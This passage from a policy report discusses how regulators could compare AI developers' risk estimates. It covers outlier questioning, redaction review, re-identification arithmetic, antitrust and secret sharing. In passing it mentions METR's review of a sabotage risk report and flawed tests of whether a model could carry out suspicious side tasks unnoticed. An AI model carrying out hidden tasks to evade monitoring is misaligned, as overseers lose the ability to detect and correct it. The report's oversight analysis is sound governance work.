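The AI Office is currently best placed to require comparable submissions. The American and British institutes have relevant skills but no legal power to compel developers. The states have that power, but the question they ask doesn't produce comparable answers.

### When companies are missing

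Coverage matters because a supervisor finds outliers by comparing each developer with the median, and the median depends on who takes part. Suppose seven developers estimate how many percentage points a reference model adds to a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task. American developers A to E answer 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and Chinese developers F and G answer 1 and 1.5. The supervisor questions any developer whose answer is below half the median. These numbers are invented, and Chinese developers could equally be the most cautious.

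| Who takes part | Median | Half the median | Developers questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 5 | 2.5 | A, F and G |
| American developers only | 6 | 3 | A |
| All except D and E, the most cautious | 2 | 1 | None |
| All except A, F and G, the least cautious | 6.5 | 3.25 | None |

If the two most cautious developers don't take part, the median falls so far that no developer looks lenient and B and C look alarmist, even though A, F and G have not changed their answers. If the three least cautious don't take part, the remaining answers look sound because the ones that needed questioning are missing. A voluntary exercise is more likely to have the second problem, since lenient developers have the most to lose by joining.

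A supervisor can check how much missing answers matter by calculating the median with those answers set as low as possible, then as high as possible. If only the five American developers answer, the median of all seven must lie between 5 and 7, whatever F and G would have said. A's answer of 2 is less than half of either figure, so the supervisor can question A with confidence. If D and E are missing instead, the full median could be anywhere from 1.5 to 5. A, F and G would all be outliers if the median were 5, but no developer would be if it were 1.5, so the supervisor can't draw a conclusion without more answers or an outside estimate.

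Chinese developers are the hardest to include. The AI Act covers them if they offer their models in the EU, but the Commission would find it harder to enforce a fine against a company with no European business. The FRONTIER Act's strictest duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. These thresholds fit the sponsors' aim of regulating a "handful of companies", as a co-sponsor puts it in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. They would probably cover all five best-known American developers but might miss a smaller company such as DeepSeek.

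A supervisor can partly make up for this by using a Chinese open-weight model as a reference case. It would then learn how dangerous the American companies thought the model was, but not how the Chinese company judged it.

### What to do about a low answer

An unusually low answer is a reason to ask questions, and the supervisor should start with the ones that are easiest to answer. Suppose A has answered 2 and the median is 6. The supervisor asks A which tests it ran, what kind of attacker it assumed and which evidence it discounted. It could give A 14 days to reply, the time the FRONTIER Act would give a developer to respond to its assessor. If A assumed that the novice had no laboratory, and the instructions didn't specify whether the novice had one, the fault lies in the instructions and the supervisor can close the case.

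If the explanation doesn't account for the gap, A should have different employees repeat the assessment, and the supervisor should give them the same test results, attacker and safeguards as everyone else. If their estimate is 5, the supervisor should ask whether A also used its original tests and assumptions for its own products.

A second answer of 2 still wouldn't prove A wrong, so the supervisor should then pay for an outside test. The test should cover A's newest model as well as the reference model, because A's customers will use the newest model and A has a commercial interest only in the judgment about that one. Such tests have to be rare, because a supervisor that ordered an assessment as thorough as METR's of Anthropic for every low answer would soon run out of assessors.

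Penalties should wait for the result of the outside test. Until then, the supervisor could ask A not to loosen any safeguards, which would burden A little if its estimate turned out to be right. If the test found serious danger in A's own model, the Commission could use Article 93. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model, but only for an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a low estimate of another company's model would fall far short of that standard. A provisional order would last at most 45 days.

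In the EU, Article 91 of the AI Act would support the request for an explanation, and Article 92 would support the outside test, at least of A's own model. The repeat assessment has the weakest legal basis because Article 91 covers supplying information rather than doing new work. The AI Office might obtain the repeat assessment through the "structured dialogue" that the Act allows before a formal request, but A could refuse.

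### What a law would have to add

A legislature could make the exercise compulsory with a short addition to existing law. For example:

> At least once a year, every covered developer shall assess the reference cases the supervisor designates, under the conditions and in the format the supervisor sets, and shall submit its estimates and reasons by the same date.

In the EU, a requirement for comparable submissions would fit in Article 55 of the AI Act, alongside the duty to evaluate models. In the United States, it would fit in the FRONTIER Act's section on developers' reports. California or New York could add it to their laws, but the FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing new duties of this kind, so a state would have to act before Congress passed it.

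The law would also need to require the supervisor to investigate unexplained low answers, and give it a clear right to order a repeat assessment and an outside test. The law should state that an unusual answer is not an offence in itself, or developers will submit their guess at the median instead of their own judgment. It should apply to any company that offers a sufficiently capable model in the market, wherever the company is based, and set a fine for refusing to answer.

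Some American lawmakers have proposed stronger measures. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in September 2026, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Judging a few reference cases would burden developers much less than holding back a product until the government had tested it.

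The Commission could move faster by adding a common exercise to the Code of Practice, which would not need new legislation. The exercise would reach only the companies that sign the code, however, and Meta refused to sign in 2025. The six companies in the White House agreement could also try a reference case at one of their regular meetings, if secrecy duties and antitrust law allowed it. A voluntary trial would show whether the cases worked, and a legislature could then require the companies that had not taken part to join.

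## How to compare developers without exposing their secrets

A supervisor that asks developers to explain their risk judgments will receive material they have good reasons to keep from one another, such as training methods and attacks that got past their safeguards. A developer can also cite those reasons to avoid defending an embarrassing judgment. The supervisor has to distinguish legitimate secrecy from excuses before it decides what to publish.

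Using a reference case reduces the risk of exposing secrets. A developer reveals little about its own products when it estimates the danger of someone else's open-weight model. Its notes on how it drew out the model's abilities are more sensitive, and evidence about its own unreleased models is even more sensitive.

### What a developer may reasonably withhold

In its October update on evaluators, Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because malicious actors could use some of it and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing and training. Commercially sensitive information includes both ordinary trade secrets and knowledge that would help competitors build more powerful models sooner. The difference matters because a competitor's faster progress may endanger people outside both companies. Embarrassing information is a separate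 category.

| Kind of information | Example | Whom to keep it from | Who should still see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | Customer contracts or a planned release date | Competitors and the public | The regulator and outside assessors, if it bears on the risk judgment |
| Help for attackers | A working jailbreak | Anyone who doesn't need it to judge or fix the flaw | A few named staff at the regulator, and any developer with the same flaw |
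| Help for competitors' progress | A more efficient training method | Competitors, and therefore the public | The regulator and outside assessors, if it bears on the risk judgment |
| Embarrassment | A safety test that the company ran badly | Nobody, once the company has had time to correct factual errors | Everyone |

None of these is a good reason to withhold relevant evidence from a regulator that can keep it safe. The right category can also change over time. For example, publishing the details of a gap in a developer's classifiers, like the one Anthropic disclosed in August, would help attackers while the gap is open. After the developer closes it, the fact that it went unnoticed for eleven months is mostly embarrassing.

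Supervisors should be most careful with claims that disclosure would speed up competitors. Such a claim may be true, and secrecy may then serve the public, but secrecy also protects the company's lead. Supervisors could ask whether the company would show the material to someone who can't use it to train a model. A company worried only about competitors should let a regulator read it if the regulator's staff can't take the knowledge to a competitor. If the company still refuses, it may be worried about what the regulator will think.

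METR has a method for checking such claims. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, METR staff read the unredacted text and assessed the scope of the redactions and whether the stated reasons for them were right. They also asked whether each redaction struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

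Anthropic had made five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and thought that the public safety label should also mention operational security. It accepted that publishing any of the five would do Anthropic some harm and tell the public little about the risk, but thought that Anthropic could release part of one passage with little harm. Two of the five labels were therefore imprecise, even in a case where METR had no serious complaint. A supervisor should require developers to give a specific reason for every redaction, and have someone who has read the original check it.

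Checking the redactions doesn't reveal what a company left out of its report altogether. Anthropic told METR privately that its tests of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed were methodologically flawed, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. METR included the disclosure in its review. Readers need to know when an experiment was flawed, and attackers and competitors gain little from learning it.

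The number of marked redactions is a poor measure of a report's openness, because a report with none can still rest on evidence that nobody outside the developer can see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found this in Anthropic's February report, which relied substantially on internal test suites, monitoring and a staff survey that it only summarised.

### The October assessment and its missing evidence

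METR's October 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic shows that readers can lose a lot of information even when an assessor has unusually good access. METR's team worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and, according to Bot Mutiny, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

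Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't see much of the evidence behind them.

METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. It did so in a statement at the top of the assessment, then listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the evidence METR could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR described redactions in the text where they affected a particular conclusion,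 although some were hard to describe clearly without revealing the secret.

Readers can use these disclosures to decide how far to rely on the published evidence. In its earlier four-company pilot, METR stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where the report noted it, so readers could judge those conclusions mostly on the published evidence. For the October assessment, they have to trust METR. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent team might have reached a different answer from the same files.

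Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but considers them acceptable if there would have been no assessment without them. He also suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full version.

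Anthropic's reason justifies keeping the evidence from the public, since OpenAI could read anything published, but it doesn't justify limiting the evidence to an assessor that Anthropic has agreed to work with. A regulator with the same files could give them to a second team, without telling it what METR had concluded, and publish whether the two agreed.

METR's right to describe redactions is also weaker in practice because, as METR acknowledges, criticising them could affect its future access to companies. An ordinary redaction statement wouldn't cover questions that an assessor never got to answer. For example, partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR reported this, but a regulator should require assessors to report every check that a company cancels, so that disclosure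 doesn't depend on an assessor's willingness to speak up.

### Why five answers can't be anonymous

Bank supervisors can protect individual banks by publishing results without names. When 40 banks estimate the same risk, a chart of their answers shows how widely they differ, but a reader can't easily tell which bank gave which answer. With three or five AI developers, a reader may be able to work out who gave which answer from the same unnamed statistics (re-identification).

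Suppose developers A, B and C estimate that a reference model adds 2, 6 and 10 percentage points to a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task. The supervisor publishes only the average, which is 6. If A and B tell each other their answers, they can calculate C's:

3 × 6 − 2 − 6 = 10

Rounding the average to the nearest whole number barely helps, because A and B can still work out that C's answer lies between 8.5 and 11.5. If two banks out of 40 tried the same thing, they would learn only the total of the other 38 answers.

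Medians and quartiles can reveal even more. Suppose five developers answer 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11. The lower quartile is 3, the median is 4 and the upper quartile is 5, so a supervisor that publishes all three reveals three of the five answers. If it also publishes the average, 5, anyone can work out that the lowest and highest answers sum to 13, and the developer that answered 2 can work out that another answered 11.

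The supervisor can also reveal an answer by publishing two harmless-looking figures at different times. Suppose it publishes an average of 5 for five answers. One developer then withdraws, and the supervisor publishes a corrected average of 4 for the same case. The withdrawn answer must have been 5 × 5 − 4 × 4 = 9.

Readers may be able to combine a published minimum with other public information to identify the developer that gave it. Suppose the supervisor announces that the lowest of five estimates was 1 point. Three developers have already stated in their system cards that they consider the reference model much more dangerous than that, so only D or E could have given the estimate. E answered 4, so it knows that D answered 1. A journalist can't be sure which it was but could ask both companies, and either might then feel the pressure that led Barclays to lower its LIBOR submissions.

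Assessors already guard against this kind of inference. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns staff not to confirm even that they *lack* access to something, because a listener can learn a secret by elimination. A supervisor that said "it wasn't Google" would make the same mistake by narrowing the list of possible developers.

Adding random noise to the published figures works much better for 40 banks than for five AI developers. If one firm changes its answer by 10 points, the average moves by 0.25 points in a group of 40 and by 2 points in a group of five. Noise large enough to hide that change would hardly affect the usefulness of the banks' average, but it would obscure most of what the public could learn from the developers' average.

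### Competition law

Developers might also refuse to share their estimates because they fear breaking antitrust law. The law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and exchanging commercially sensitive information can help them reach such agreements. A competitor that knew a developer's planned release date, for example, could safely delay its own product. A developer's estimate of an open-weight model's danger is not very commercially sensitive.

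The legal risk is much lower if a regulator collects each developer's answers separately, because the developers then share nothing with one another. The regulator could ask for release dates, which it needs to study how commercial pressure affects estimates, and keep them confidential. The risk would return if the regulator circulated the submissions. It would also return if developers met beforehand to agree on their answers, which would also spoil the comparison.

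Companies have recent reasons to be cautious. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in September 2026, alleging that their leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The suit concerns the pace of development rather than an exchange of risk estimates, and the allegation doesn't show that anyone broke the law. But since public statements led to a lawsuit, company lawyers will probably worry that private meetings could too.

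In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published experts' answers to the harder question of whether the law should specially protect AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies. Several thought courts could use the existing "rule of reason", under which they weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

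One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that the law allows agencies to excuse harm to competition because of a safety benefit, and cited *National Society of Professional Engineers*, in which the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Both warnings apply much more strongly to an agreement to delay products than to a comparison that leaves each developer free to make its own decisions.

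The experts also suggested using business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. Developers could describe a voluntary comparison in which an independent organiser collects sealed answers, nobody discusses release dates, and no company promises to act on the results. The department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) are also updating their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The new version could include such a comparison as an example.

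A broad antitrust exemption looks politically difficult, and unnecessary for comparing developers' risk judgments. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports one attempt in Congress. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies' requests to Congress and regulators for protection that would let them coordinate a slowdown. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than this debate suggests. Supporters of a comparison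 would be wise to keep it separate from the campaign for an exemption.

### What each remedy hides and loses

A supervisor has several ways to limit what other people learn from a comparison, and each also removes something useful.

| Remedy | What it hides | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator as sole recipient | All submissions, from competitors and the public | Outsiders can't check the regulator, and one theft could expose every developer |
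| Private feedback on a developer's own position | Competitors' names and exact answers | Developers learn roughly where the median is and may move towards it |
| Delayed publication | Current products and plans | The public learns about a problem when it may be too late to act |
| Banded publication | Exact answers | Readers miss small changes, and a band with one developer in it may identify that developer |
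| Secure room | Documents, from copying and most theft | Readers can't easily rerun tests with their own tools, and they remember what they read |
| Joint computation on encrypted inputs | Individual answers, even from the organiser | Nobody sees the reasons or knows whom to question |

Making the regulator the sole recipient is the simplest remedy, and the only one that easily allows follow-up questions. But a regulator with files from five developers would be a more attractive target for attackers than METR, which has disclosed two security incidents (METR, 2026). In March, attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models. In May, attackers systematically probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near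 misses.

The regulator could copy some of METR's precautions. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, gives each unreleased model an animal codename, and lets only the researchers working on a model's evaluation see its outputs. The regulator would protect developers even better by holding less information. Developers could send it their estimates and written reasons for the reference case, but keep evidence about unreleased models in a secure room at their own offices, where the regulator's staff and an outside assessor could read it. Developers would have to preserve these files unchanged so that they couldn't remove anything before a second visit.

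Private feedback lets developers correct their mistakes without learning exactly what their competitors said. For example, the regulator could tell A only that its estimate was less than half the median. If A had answered 2, it would learn that the median was above 4. To stop A from using this to guess the "right" answer next time, the regulator should give feedback only on cases it doesn't plan to repeat.

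Publishing averages in bands reduces what cooperating developers can work out about another developer's answer. Suppose the regulator had reported that the average of A, B and C's estimates was between 4 and 8, instead of exactly 6. The three answers would sum to between 12 and 24. After subtracting their own 2 and 6, A and B would know only that C's answer was between 4 and 16. The regulator should fix the bands before it sees the answers, because otherwise it could choose them to hide an outlier. Delaying publication would protect C further, but frontier models are now replaced so quickly that a year's delay might hide a lenient judgment until the model was obsolete.

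### Adding up answers that nobody sees

If developers don't trust any organiser with their answers, they can calculate a joint result without showing their individual answers to anyone. One way is secret sharing, in which each participant splits its number into random pieces that mean nothing separately, so the number stays hidden as it would with encryption.

Suppose A, B and C again have the answers 2, 6 and 10. They agree to keep only the last two digits of every sum, so that 202 becomes 2. Each developer picks two random numbers between 0 and 99, then chooses a third so that the three add up to its answer under this rule. It keeps one number and sends one to each of the other developers.

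| Developer | Answer | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Ordinary sum of the pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 41 | 77 | 84 | 202 |
| B | 6 | 15 | 58 | 33 | 106 |
| C | 10 | 92 | 29 | 89 | 210 |
| Total received | | 148, so 48 | 164, so 64 | 206, so 6 | |

Each developer adds up the pieces it holds and announces the last two digits of the total. A announces 48, B announces 64 and C announces 6. These add up to 118, and the last two digits, 18, are the correct sum of the three answers. Dividing 18 by 3 gives the average, 6.

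A has received 15 from B and 92 from C, but can't infer anything about their answers from either number. Even after the announcements, A can work out only that B's and C's answers sum to 16. But if A and B cooperate, they can subtract their own answers from the total of 18 and find that C's answer is 10. Secret sharing protects the inputs during the calculation but can't prevent others from deducing them from the correct result, so with so few developers, the choice of what to calculate matters more than the encryption.

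More elaborate versions can calculate less revealing results, such as whether any answer is below half the median, and could warn only the developer concerned. But a developer could still enter a false number, and no one could ask it why its answer was low. To discourage lying, each developer could deposit a sealed copy of its answer and reasons with a court or auditor, to be opened only if an investigation began. Secret sharing would suit a first voluntary trial, in which companies wanted to know how much they disagreed, but a regulator that intends to question outliers needs to know who they are.

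### What the public needs to see

If only the regulator sees the answers, the secrecy also hides the regulator's own mistakes. It might accept weak explanations from a company that its government wants to succeed, or fail to follow up because it lacks staff. To check for this, the public needs some evidence about the regulator's decisions, and the regulator can publish most of that evidence without revealing a developer's secrets.

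It should name the developers that took part and those that refused or withdrew, since their absence can change the result. It should wait until a case is retired to publish the instructions that every developer received, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. It should also report how many answers it questioned, how many explanations it accepted and what any outside tests found. For example, the EBA's counts for its market exercise let readers ask whether supervisors had accepted banks' explanations too easily.

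A public summary of one round might read:

> Five developers took part and none withdrew. The highest estimate was between five and ten times the lowest. We questioned two developers, accepted one's explanation and ordered an outside test for the other. The test supported the higher estimates, and that developer has revised its method. We withheld the test method because publishing it would help attackers. An outside assessor has read the full file and agrees that this summary omits nothing else that affects our conclusion.

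This summary doesn't name outliers, because naming a developer after a single low answer could encourage herding. The regulator has no duty to protect developers from embarrassment, and the concern about herding no longer applies if an outside test finds that a developer's product is much more dangerous than the developer claimed. Customers and the public then need to know which product it is, even if the regulator has to keep the details of the danger secret.

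Someone other than the regulator should also be able to read everything. A legislature could appoint an auditor to select closed files at random, including files in which the regulator accepted the developer's explanation, and give them to reviewers who don't know what the regulator decided. The auditor could then publish how often the reviewers would have accepted the explanations that the regulator accepted. Readers would learn whether the regulator was lenient without learning anything about how Anthropic or OpenAI trains its models.
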